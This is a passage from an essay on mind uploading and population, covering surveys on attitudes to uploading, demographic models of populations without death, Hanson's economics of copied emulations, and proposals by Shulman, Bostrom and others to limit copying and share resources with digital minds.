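Uploading has to compete with staying in a healthy body. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* found that 41% of Britons would like to live forever if they could stop ageing at the age they most desired and keep their mental abilities, while 42% would not. Wording makes a big difference. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports a survey of 5,153 British adults that asked only about living forever if scientists could engineer it. In that survey, 19% were in favour, and 13% wanted to have their bodies frozen for later revival.

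Religion will probably deter some people from uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found that moral approval of uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Even life-extension enthusiasts have doubts. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, only 43% of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today.

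These numbers could rise quickly once uploads existed. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* found that ordinary people's judgements fit a very minimal idea of what survival requires, and talking with an uploaded relative might persuade more of them that uploads survive than philosophical arguments could.

Doubt would affect when people upload as well as how many do. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years and thinks there is a 50% chance that a destructive scan would kill her. If she uploaded now, she would risk all 40 years. If she waited until she had six months to live, she would risk only those six months, and she would still get everything uploading offers if the scan worked. She would do better to wait unless she was afraid of dying suddenly.

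But last-minute uploads free no more housing or food than ordinary deaths do. If 38% of the people who die each year uploaded this way, they would add about 23 million uploads a year without easing crowding. A scan that left the body unharmed would remove the risk, and far more young people might agree to it, but their bodies would still need housing and food.

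## Population when people stop dying but are not copied

On present trends, the world's population will stop growing this century even without uploading. The United Nations (2024) expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Newspapers were still using the 10.3 billion figure in July 2026, for example in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

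The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier and lower peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (红星新闻, 2026). They estimate that women worldwide now average about 2.2 children or fewer, which may already be too few to replace their parents' generation. Fertility is still trending down in 219 of the countries and territories they studied, and they found none where it had clearly levelled off.

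These forecasts assume that people go on dying of old age. Without those deaths, population size would depend almost entirely on births.

### If nobody dies

Suppose nobody ever dies again, and start with a founding generation of G people who have not yet had children. Let r be the generation ratio, the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before it, which is roughly the number of children per woman divided by two. The founders have rG children and r²G grandchildren, and all of them stay alive. If r is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling:

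G + rG + r²G + r³G + … = G/(1 − r)

With 1.5 children per woman, r is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4G. FAWS's figure of 200 times the original population comes from the same formula, with 1.99 children per couple. At exactly two children per woman, each generation adds G people, so the population grows linearly forever. Above two, each generation is bigger than the last and growth is exponential.

| Children per woman | r | Total after four more generations | Ceiling |
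|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3G | 1.3G |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9G | 2G |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.1G | 4G |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 4.5G | 20G |
| 2.0 | 1 | 5G | None (linear growth) |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.1G | None (exponential growth) |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 13.2G | None (exponential growth) |

Four generations take about 120 years if people have children at 30. Over that period, population size depends little on whether women average 1.9 children or 2.2, although the population has an upper limit only at 1.9.

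G is smaller than the whole population, because many people alive today have already had their children. About half of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 30. If they and all their descendants averaged 1.5 children per woman, the ceiling would be 4.1 billion older people plus four times 4.1 billion, or about 20 billion. The ceiling would be about 12 billion at one child per woman and about 86 billion at 1.9.

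### Accidents and later childbearing

Even without ageing, a population with fewer than two children per woman would eventually shrink if accidents and other causes killed one person in 1,000 each year. With 1.5 children per woman and 30 years between generations, it would peak at about 3.1G after some 230 years. These deaths lower the peak more when fertility is closer to two. At 1.9 children per woman, the population would peak at about 9.5G instead of 20G, after roughly seven centuries. At two, it would level off at about 33G, when deaths equalled births.

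If nobody dies, having children later slows population growth but does not lower the level at which the population stops growing. At 1.5 children per woman, the population would reach 90% of that level in about 210 years if people had children at 30, and in about 420 years if they had them at 60. The delay would give people more time to build houses and find new sources of food.

It is less certain that women would go on having so few children. Today's averages come from women who have about 30 fertile years. If a cure for ageing kept women fertile, one who had a child every 100 years would have ten in a 1,000-year life. If that were typical, r would be about 5, even though women would have children far less often than they do now.

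### How long births take to outweigh deaths

People who defend life extension often point out that births affect population more than deaths do. IEET's *Longevity = Overpopulation* makes this case with an imaginary population of 1,000 people who live to 80 and have two children per woman at age 20. It argues that raising fertility slightly above two would add more people than abolishing death.

Raising the birth rate above replacement eventually adds more people than ending death does, but it can take a very long time. Suppose a population would gain 250 people every 20 years if death disappeared. If people still died at 80 but had 2.2 children per woman, each generation would be 10% larger than the one before, which adds few people at first. The population with more births would take about 400 years to overtake the one without deaths.

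Over a few decades, longer lives can affect population size more than extra births. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares their effects up to 2050. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the UN projects 5.5 million in 2050. It would have 6.3 million that year with Japan's death rates, or 5.9 million if its fertility immediately rose to replacement level. At least 28 countries and territories would likewise lose fewer people by extending lives than by raising fertility. China is an exception, because it would have 1.41 billion people in 2050 with Japan's death rates and 1.51 billion with replacement fertility.

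Even if people stopped dying altogether, the population would not explode within a few years. In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, More quotes a 2002 calculation by Olshansky, who assumed that deaths in the United States fell to zero while births continued at 15 per 1,000 people a year. He put the doubling time at 53 years, though growth of 1.5% a year would double a population in about 47. Either way, the population would grow more slowly than it did during the baby boom after the Second World War. Births per 1,000 people would also fall as more of the population passed childbearing age, unless the treatment kept them fertile.

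### Projections for Sweden and the world

In 2010, the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova published projections for Sweden, starting from its 2005 population of 9 million. More summarises their results.

| Scenario | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Down by a third |
| Ageing stops at 60 for 10% of people | −28% |
| The same, with another 1% of people joining each year and 5% always refusing | −13.5% |
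| Ageing stops at 60 for everyone | +22% |
| From 60, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +22% |
| The same fall starts at 40 | +47% |

If everyone stopped ageing at 60, half the men would live past 134 and half the women past 180. Sweden's population would grow 22% over a century to about 11 million in 2105, over 80% more than the roughly 6 million it would have without treatment. Starting rejuvenation at 40 would more than double the population compared with no treatment.

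*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* explains the slow growth. The Gavrilovs said that if women average fewer than two children, a "chain reaction" of growth cannot happen and the population approaches an upper limit. They had chosen Sweden for its unusually detailed records and had not made a projection for the world.

Barry Hughes and colleagues modeled the world's population in a 2015 paper, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*. They imagined treatments that kept people fertile and nearly eliminated death and illness from disease over 20 years, starting as early as 2020. The population reached 14.8 billion in 2100 and was still growing, compared with 10.1 billion without the treatments. That forecast assumed 1.9 children per woman, according to Pomerleau's *what happens when we defeat aging* (2015). With one child per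 woman, the population was 11.6 billion, and with three it was 20 billion.

In the projection, the treatments would add 4.7 billion people by 2100, almost half the population expected without them. De Grey, whose foundation sponsored the work, wrote that growth with the treatments "only rather modestly exceeds" growth without them, but Pomerleau rightly doubted that this was a fair summary. Hughes and colleagues warned that it might become nearly impossible to reduce the share of people who are undernourished unless food production improved in ways they could not foresee. The population in 2100 is also a poor guide to its eventual size, since it would be close to its ceiling by then at one child per woman but could keep growing for centuries at 1.9.

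The model also assumed that nearly everyone would get the treatment. Hughes and colleagues thought that even the richest countries could not afford to give it to most people at an initial price of $10,000 per year of healthy life added. Poor countries would struggle at half that price, even with discounts of up to 95%. If only rich countries could pay, the population would grow much less, because their birth rates are already low.

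More people might not be a bad thing. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley consider a treatment that delays ageing by 20 years. The population would still fall after its peak, but more slowly, and they count the extra people as a benefit. They estimate that the treatment would raise income per person by at least 50%, partly because a larger share of people could work and partly because larger populations are more productive. Their argument is a good reason not to fear moderate life extension, but it applies less well to 1,000-year lives, which could keep a population growing for centuries.

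### Limits on births

Some philosophers think overpopulation is a reason not to extend life. Peter Singer thought there would "soon be more people than the world can support", according to the philosopher John K. Davis's ORBITER article *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*. In response, More says that a doctor would not withhold treatment from a child with pneumonia on the grounds that she might later step on people's toes. Davis also wants people to live longer, but he would make them accept a limit on how many children they have.

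Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour calculated that a billion people living to 150 on average would triple in number in 125 years if women averaged 1.5 children. To limit the growth to a third, women would have to average 0.5 children, which agrees with the formula G/(1 − r). Davis also says the tripled population would stay at 3 billion indefinitely. That can't be right if people still die at around 150, because each generation would be a quarter smaller than the last.

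They later revised their method to include deaths from causes other than ageing. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis, 2023) reports that an average lifespan of 120 years would not add many people at the birth rates of rich countries, but that an average of 1,000 years could cause severe overpopulation even at very low birth rates.

Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice, under which people may extend their lives or have as many children as they wish, but not both. He defends it with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict people's liberty to stop them harming others. People who could not afford life extension, or did not want it, would otherwise suffer overcrowding caused by those who had it. He adds that anyone who chose the treatment would have agreed to the limit.

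The obvious objection is that people who want both would not have agreed freely, and that the policy harms them by denying them what they most want. Davis answers that if frustrating people's wishes were enough to harm them, governments could not ban drunk driving. He also suggests that people may have a right to the medical help they need for a normal lifespan, but not for an abnormally long one.

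The example of the drunk driver shows only that some wishes may be overruled. Wanting a child is much more serious than wanting to drive drunk, and one more birth adds very little to crowding. Davis accepts that he may be wrong about harm, in which case we would have to weigh a population crisis against the frustration of would-be parents. If the crisis were severe, the case for his policy would be strong.

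A more practical objection is that governments probably could not enforce a limit on children. If so, the objectors say, radical life extension is likely to be wrong. Davis rejects this conclusion, but enforcement would be hard. Officials would have to know who was having treatment, and would need a rule for people who had four children before asking for treatment at 50.

A law might not be necessary, however. More points out that fertility in China had fallen from six children per woman to fewer than three before the one-child policy began. Fertility is now 1.16 in China and 0.75 in Hong Kong, according to *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*. At Hong Kong's rate, the ceiling would be 1.6G. Nobody knows whether birth rates would stay that low if people had centuries to change their minds about having children.

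The bioethicist John Harris also thinks it might be better to limit births than lifespans, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. In a survey of 198 Britons described in the same paper, 69% preferred an imaginary world of 2 million people who lived to 100 over one of 64 million who lived to 75. When people in the larger population already lived to 150, only 52% chose the world of 2 million people who lived to 200. The survey was small, but it suggests that people willing to give up births for a few extra decades of life might not do so for extra centuries.

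Mind Matters' *What If Technology Causes Some People to Live Forever?* reports that the bioethicists Francesca Minerva and Adrian Rorheim expect rejuvenation to force decisions about resources and population growth. If people uploaded instead of rejuvenating their bodies, these decisions would depend on when they uploaded.

### Bodies and uploads as two populations

Let E be the number of embodied people and U the number of uploads. Suppose everyone who uploads makes a one-for-one move, and uploads do not copy themselves or have children. Each year:

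change in E = births − deaths − moves

change in U = moves − uploads that end

change in E + U = births − deaths − uploads that end

Moves do not appear in the last line, because someone who uploads leaves one group and joins the other. Uploading can still change the total indirectly, by preventing a death or by removing someone from the biological population before they have children.

If people upload only when they are about to die, each upload replaces a death, so E is unchanged and the uploads add to the population, as in the town of 10,000. About 62 million people die each year, so if all of them uploaded, there would be about 3.1 billion uploads after 50 years. If only 38% did, as in the study by Thornton and colleagues, there would be about 1.2 billion.

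These figures assume that clinics can handle everyone from the first year, though they would probably need decades to reach that capacity. On the other hand, annual deaths will probably rise as the world's population ages.

If medicine saved the same 62 million people a year by keeping their bodies alive, there would be 3.1 billion more people with biological bodies after 50 years. Uploading would put them in computers instead, so Davis would have much less reason to limit births because of crowding. But uploading people just before they would have died would prevent future crowding without relieving any that already existed.

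The number of uploads could eventually level off. If 62 million new uploads arrived each year and 1% of all uploads ended each year, because their owners chose to stop or the companies running them failed, the total would level off at 6.2 billion. If only 0.1% ended each year, it would level off at 62 billion. Even if no upload ever ended, low fertility would limit the total, because each upload requires a birth. With 1.5 children per woman, the founding generation and its descendants could never exceed four times the size of the founding generation, counting both biological people and uploads.

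### What it takes to reduce the number of bodies

The number of bodies falls only if people upload before they would have died. In a stationary population of 8 billion where everyone lives to exactly 80 and parents have just enough children to replace themselves, there are 100 million births and deaths each a year, and equal numbers of people at every age. If everyone now uploads at 60, the quarter of the population between 60 and 80 no longer have bodies, so the number of bodies falls to 6 billion.

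The table compares the effects of different upload ages after 50 years. The comparison assumes that everyone already past the chosen age uploads at the start, that people have their children before uploading, and that no uploaded person dies.

| What people do | Embodied people | Uploads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die at 80 | 8 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| Upload at 80 | 8 billion | 5 billion | 13 billion |
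| Upload at 60 | 6 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| Upload at 40 | 4 billion | 9 billion | 13 billion |
| Stay in bodies that never die | 13 billion | 0 | 13 billion |

Uploading earlier moves more people into computers but leaves the total at 13 billion. It also reduces the number of bodies only once. After everyone over 60 has uploaded, the number of bodies stays at 6 billion, while the number of uploads keeps rising by 100 million a year.

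The reduction would be larger in an ageing population. If women had long averaged 1.5 children, about a third of people in this model would be over 60, so universal uploading at 60 would remove about a third of the bodies. But that population would already be shrinking by a quarter every generation, so there would be less need to reduce it.

People who upload before having children reduce the number of bodies more than those who upload afterwards, because their children and grandchildren never exist. Suppose 10% of each generation upload at 20 and have no children, while everyone else has two children per woman at around 30 and dies at 80. Each generation is then 10% smaller than the last. After 90 years there are about 24% fewer bodies, nearly the same reduction as if everyone had uploaded at 60, and the number of bodies keeps falling.

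Fewer births cause almost all of that continuing fall. If the same 10% stayed in their bodies but had no children, the population would shrink at the same rate in the long run. If uploads could have embodied children using stored eggs and sperm, uploading at a young age might not reduce births at all.

People who doubted they would survive uploading would have good reason not to do it this early. A later cure for ageing would make it even harder to keep the number of bodies down. In the same population of 8 billion, 100 million people would still be born each year, but hardly anyone would die. Nearly 100 million people a year would have to upload to stop the number of bodies rising, and most of them could otherwise have expected centuries of healthy life in their own bodies.

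Uploading may also arrive too late to relieve the crowding the argument is about. The neuroscientists' median forecast for the first human emulation is 2125. By then, the world's population would be about 40 years past its peak on the UN's projection and nearly 70 on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's. The population could still be large, but the number of embodied people would probably be falling each year even if nobody uploaded.

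## Population when uploads can be copied

Copying removes the limit that low birth rates put on the number of uploads. One upload could become a billion without anyone having a child, and Hanson has argued since 1994 that people would have strong financial reasons to let this happen.

### Hanson's argument

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with only her memories and training. If she doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, she will probably agree as long as she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, nobody has to give the copy money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

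The rest of the argument follows from her decision:

1. Copying is fast and cheap. A copy needs no childhood or schooling and can start work at once.
2. As long as an upload can earn more than it costs to run, somebody gains by making another.
3. Each new copy competes for work, so wages fall.
4. Copying stops when wages reach the lowest level that any capable upload will accept. In the long run this is close to subsistence income, just enough to keep the upload's hardware running.
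5. More workers produce more, so total wealth grows even as each upload gets poorer.

Suppose 1,000 lawyers earn $100 an hour each, and an upload costs $5 an hour to run. The first copy makes a profit of $95 an hour for itself and its lenders. If copying continues until a million lawyers earn $5 an hour each, their total pay rises from $100,000 to $5 million an hour, but each lawyer's pay falls by 95%. Pay would fall in other professions too, because copies could borrow money to retrain.

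In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. He doesn't think these uploads need be miserable, because a pleasant virtual world costs little and they would never go hungry or fall ill.

Embodied people couldn't compete at such wages either, but those who owned land, shares or loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, agreed with him about this on Econlib (2011). His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought population growth made people richer. People whose only asset was their ability to work would be much worse off.

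### How fast the numbers could grow

For most of *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. If the number of uploads doubled at the same rate, 1,000 uploads would become 8.4 billion after 23 months, more than today's world population.

Humans have never multiplied nearly that fast. Hanson estimates in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and every 1,000 years when most farmed. Living standards changed little in those eras, so population must have grown at roughly the same pace. The Hutterites, a religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century, by Hanson's account. Even at that rate, 1,000 people would take about 320 years to become 8 billion, assuming 30-year generations.

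Hanson expects such fast growth mainly because factories could make workers as well as machines. If a company doubles its machines today, it soon runs out of skilled people to operate them, and each extra machine adds less than the last. An upload economy could add a worker for every machine. He also points to 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could still reproduce itself in about five weeks.

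In his review at Econlib, Caplan called Hanson's prediction that the economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". He listed obstacles such as zoning laws, shortages of natural resources, and essential jobs that uploads did badly and slower humans would have to do. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's present growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before the farming and industrial revolutions, and that he was describing what would happen once the obstacles were gone. In a 2016 rejoinder at Econlib, Caplan said that an economy doubling every month would meet new obstacles ever faster, so overcoming the first few would not be enough.

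Hanson's other argument for monthly doubling comes from history, and it is weak because two past changes are very little evidence for a third. He assumes that the next change will speed up growth by about as much as the last two did. By his figures, the economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* has industry growing about 60 times faster than farming. Today's economy doubles about every 15 years. A 250-fold speedup would cut that to about three weeks, and a 60-fold speedup to about three months.

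He had used more cautious assumptions in an earlier model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, treats uploads and other intelligent machines as workers who can replace humans. Output depends on four things:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is the number of workers, human or machine, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents determine how much each input contributes. In his main example, computer prices halve every two years and the economy grows at 45% a year, doubling about every 18 months.

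The number of workers grows faster than the economy because workers' total pay grows as fast as output, while wages fall as fast as computer prices. As continuous rates, output rises by 45% a year and the wage falls by 35%, so the workforce grows by about 80% a year and doubles about every ten months.

Recent data on computer hardware suggest a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. The table shows how long 1,000 uploads would take to pass 8 billion at each rate, compared with humans.

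| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Time from 1,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | 1 month | 23 months |
| Stock of AI computing power in 2025 | 7.6 months | 15 years |
| New AI computing capacity | 9 months | 17 years |
| Hanson's cautious model | 10 months | 20 years |
| Hutterite families | 14 years | 320 years |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 23,000 years |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 5.7 million years |

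Upload numbers could grow faster than the stock of hardware if programmers found ways to run each upload on fewer chips, but would grow more slowly if other users outbid uploads for chips. Reaching the first 1,000 uploads might also take a long time. Running 1,000 simulations as simplified and slow as Fudan University's would take 14 million graphics processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of just over 15 million H100s, which are powerful Nvidia processors.

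Caplan is probably right that monthly doubling is too fast, at least at first. But even at the slowest rate estimated in the table, uploads would multiply far faster than any human population has. At that rate, they could within a generation use up whatever room people had saved by uploading.

### Why a few willing people would be enough

Hanson's argument requires very few volunteers, so it could hold even if most people refuse to be copied for a life of hard work at low pay. He agrees that few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages today. Suppose 999 of the first 1,000 uploads refuse all copying, while one woman agrees, and she and her copies double in number every month. After a year, they are 80% of all uploads, and after two years they are 99.99%. If all 1,000 had agreed, uploads would pass 8 billion only ten months sooner.

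Copies would also inherit her willingness much more reliably than children inherit their parents' values. Lenders would look for people like her because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson thinks similar selection would lead uploads to care less about deletion, because those who didn't mind it could take risky or temporary jobs that others refused. Most uploads in *The Age of Em* are temporary copies that end after a short task, often lasting about an hour of subjective time. The number of uploads ever created could therefore be far larger than the number running on any given day.

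One person's copies are less likely to take over the whole economy. A million copies of the same lawyer might do well at routine contracts, where clients want consistency, but they would have fewer new ideas than a million different people. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. He also expects people who copied themselves because they liked company to multiply at first and then run out of money. The most successful clans would make copies only when it was profitable.

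Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's rejoinder, asked why anyone would want as many uploads as possible. Humans often have children because they want sex, but uploads would have no such urge to make copies. Hanson's argument requires only that each lender expect a profit from one more copy, not that anyone want a huge population. Woolsey's question would be much harder to answer if copies couldn't earn enough to support themselves.

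### Bans, taxes and cartels

Hanson thinks that a ban on copying in some countries would move it to others, and that people might copy in secret even under a world government. He accepts in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could limit the number of uploads, but says this would require surveillance that is hard to manage. A single missed upload could become billions in 33 months if its copies doubled monthly.

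An illegal copy of an upload is easy to hide as a file, but it needs a computer to run. The computers and power supplies for a billion uploads would be much harder to hide, so officials might be able to prevent a population explosion without finding every illegal copy.

Hanson would prefer a tax on uploads and copies, with the money going to people who lost income. The tax would also limit how many uploads there are. If an upload cost $5 an hour to run and owed another $15 an hour in tax, copying would stop being profitable when wages fell to $20 an hour instead of $5. But each upload would still have only $5 an hour left to live on. Hanson points out that if you count each copy separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

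Uploads might instead form cartels, limiting their own numbers to keep wages up. Copies of the same person might trust one another enough to cooperate, and Hanson expects some families of copies to control copying centrally. Like a software company, such a family would charge far more than another copy costs to make. But the cartel would work only if every family that could learn the job joined it. If a family of lawyers kept its price at $50 an hour, a rival family outside the cartel could make more copies and charge $40.

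A temporary ban could make matters worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and uploads could multiply faster once it ended. Hanson thinks this would give the first few people to upload an even bigger advantage over those who came later.

### Would uploads be slaves?

Caplan's (2016) other main objection is that most uploads would be "effectively slaves" with little human personality. He expects few people to see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. At first, embodied people would decide which brains to copy, and they could choose the most docile. They could also threaten a few dozen copies of an upload, measure how well they worked, and demand the same from all the others, whereas slave owners in the past could only guess what a person was capable of. As evidence that fear can motivate people even in complex jobs, Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built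 a bomb quickly under threat of execution.

Hanson's first answer, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so unless people were scanned by force, they would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* adds that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority of the population. Hanson thinks threats of pain work better for picking cotton than for jobs that require judgement, and he expects debt to give uploads enough reason to work. Owning uploads would also bring little profit if wages barely covered the cost of running them.

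His first answer protects only the earliest volunteers, and he concedes that attitudes could change. If the law allowed slavery, he says, the owner of a single productive upload could fill a sector of the economy with its copies. Someone who stole an upload could do the same in secret.

Whether uploads were free or enslaved would greatly affect how they lived, but it would have less effect on how many there were. A slave owner would also stop making copies once another one no longer earned more than it cost. Free uploads might refuse to work for less than a comfortable wage, but slaves could not refuse, so slavery would probably lead to somewhat more uploads. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, and if they were not, they would add nobody to the population.

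### If AI can do the work more cheaply

The title of Hanson's 1994 essay refers to uploads coming before human-level AI. The essay assumes that AI is very hard to build, and in *The Age of Em* he expected AI research to be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived. This order looked more plausible in 2016 than it does now. AI systems already do much of the mathematics and programming that he thought early uploads might do, while the neuroscientists' median estimate puts a human emulation about a century away.

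The strongest objection to his forecast is that AI systems could do the same work as uploads for less money. Suppose an upload costs $5 an hour to run, but an AI system can do the same work for 50 cents. Employers won't pay the upload more than 50 cents, so every copy loses at least $4.50 an hour and no lender will pay for one. His forecast has competition pushing wages down to an upload's subsistence income, but here it pushes them below that level, so the profit that drove copying disappears.

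Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end if AI became competitive. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects the era to last perhaps a year or two before giving way to something else, possibly superhuman AI. If AI becomes competitive before uploads exist, the era he describes may never start.

Economists often point out that a worker who is worse at everything can still find a job, because the better worker's time is limited. This might help a lawyer with a biological brain, since nobody can run an AI on it. But an upload runs on a computer that the computer's owner could rent out to run an AI instead, so the upload might not benefit. It would have to earn more than the AI could on the same hardware.

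Uploads might still do jobs where customers want a human mind. Hanson's growth model allows for some work that only humans can do, for example because people see status in being served by a real person. Patients might prefer an uploaded therapist to an artificial one, or a company might trust an uploaded director more than an AI. But there would be far fewer of these jobs than there are jobs today, and some customers would insist on a person with a body.

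Without wages to pay for copying, the number of uploads would depend on how much money people had and what they wanted to do with it. An upload with $1 billion invested at 3% could spend $30 million a year, enough to keep about 680 copies running at $5 an hour each. If the cost of running a copy halved every two years, the same income would support nearly 22,000 a decade later. Parents might pay for their children's copies, and a religious group might pay for millions of converts. AI could make people rich enough to do this on a large scale, but many would surely spend the money on other things.

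### Votes, benefits and limits on copying

Public policy could also make copying worthwhile again. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that uploads and AI systems whose interests matter morally could have strong claims to resources, because they would multiply quickly and need little to live on. If the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, anyone trying to do the most good with it would have a strong reason to choose the digital minds.

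They use a basic income as an example. Suppose governments divided $10 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, or $1,250 each, and the cost of running an upload had fallen to $100 a year. If uploads also qualified, each new one would at first bring in $1,150 more than it cost. Copying would be profitable until there were 100 billion recipients with $100 each, which embodied people couldn't live on. Uploads would multiply as they do in Hanson's argument, even if none of them could find a job.

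If every copy had a vote, a party could also win elections by copying a loyal supporter. In a country with 16 million voters, doubling the number of copies 24 times, starting from that one supporter, would be enough to outvote everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that societies able to mass-produce loyal minds would have to change one person, one vote or regulate who could create such minds.

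To test whether limits on copying would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would soon restrict the machine's use, because a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. If such a rule would be fair to humans who could reproduce that fast, it may be fair to uploads too.

One way to limit copying is to require anyone who creates a digital mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. At $5 an hour, running an upload for a century would cost about $4.4 million, not counting interest. Like the prepaid server contracts in Karnofsky's story, the bond would be a weak limit as long as copies could earn enough to support themselves. It would be a stronger limit if AI had taken most of the jobs, though rich people could still make as many copies as they could afford.

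Another possibility is a quota on copies. The formula G/(1 − r) from the previous section also applies here if r is the average number of copies each upload makes. If only half of uploads could ever make a copy, and only one each, r would be 0.5 and the total could never exceed twice the original number. If every upload could make one copy, the total would have no ceiling, and each copy could make the next within minutes of starting to run. A quota of one copy each would therefore need a waiting period or a rule that copies could not make copies.

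A third suggestion is that people who copy themselves should share one vote with their copies. This would stop anyone from winning an election by copying themselves, but it could become unfair as the copies' lives diverged. After 50 years, a million copies sharing one vote might have different jobs, friends and politics, and none of them would have chosen to exist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead considers giving faster uploads more votes, which he thinks would be workable but require intrusive monitoring.

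Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think governments would have to monitor privately owned computers capable of running digital minds, partly to stop people from secretly imprisoning or abusing those minds. An uploaded inspector could search a computer, report any crimes and erase its memory of everything else. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody would gain by making them. This might deter illegal copying, but it would punish the copies for what their creator did.

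Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent would be enough to protect uploads either. A very compliant person, perhaps Hanson's lawyer, might sincerely agree to terrible conditions, and employers could then copy that person until there was an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman also want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have a good enough life, which would rule out some of the copies Hanson expects lenders to pay for.

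*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might get more well-being than any human from the same resources, or ordinary minds might outweigh humans by their numbers. Fast copying leads only to the second. The distinction matters for deciding whether one upload deserves more than one human, although a basic income would run out either way. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the later proposals are too conservative and too closely modelled on human rights. This criticism applies better to rules for unfamiliar kinds of AI than to rules for uploads, because uploads would start out with human minds.

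Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99% of resources to digital minds that use them very efficiently and 0.01% to humans. Humans could still be far richer than they are now. If the economy grew a millionfold, their 0.01% would be 100 times everything the world produces today.

Making the arrangement last would be harder. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than biological brains, an agreement that protected humans for a century would have to last 100,000 subjective years. Caplan calculates that if uploads lived through thousands of subjective years in each calendar year, and each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, humans would have about a 40% chance of losing it within a year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans' share. They admit that designing minds to agree with an arrangement may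 be wrong in itself, but think it could be acceptable if the minds had good lives and no inner conflict about it. Uploads, however, would inherit their values from the people scanned.

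## Energy, hardware and land

Premise 4, that people in virtual worlds use fewer resources than people in bodies, would be false with the computers of 2026. Uploads wouldn't eat, commute or heat homes, but each one would use thousands of times as much energy as an average person does. Computers are still far less efficient than brains, and they could improve enough to make the premise true before anybody uploads.

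### What an upload needs

To run an upload, a computer has to do arithmetic, keep a record of every synapse in memory and pass signals between its chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, depending on how much biological detail the model needs. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, more than half of all the power humanity uses. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) wrote that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He calculated that Krauss's figure implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most published estimates.

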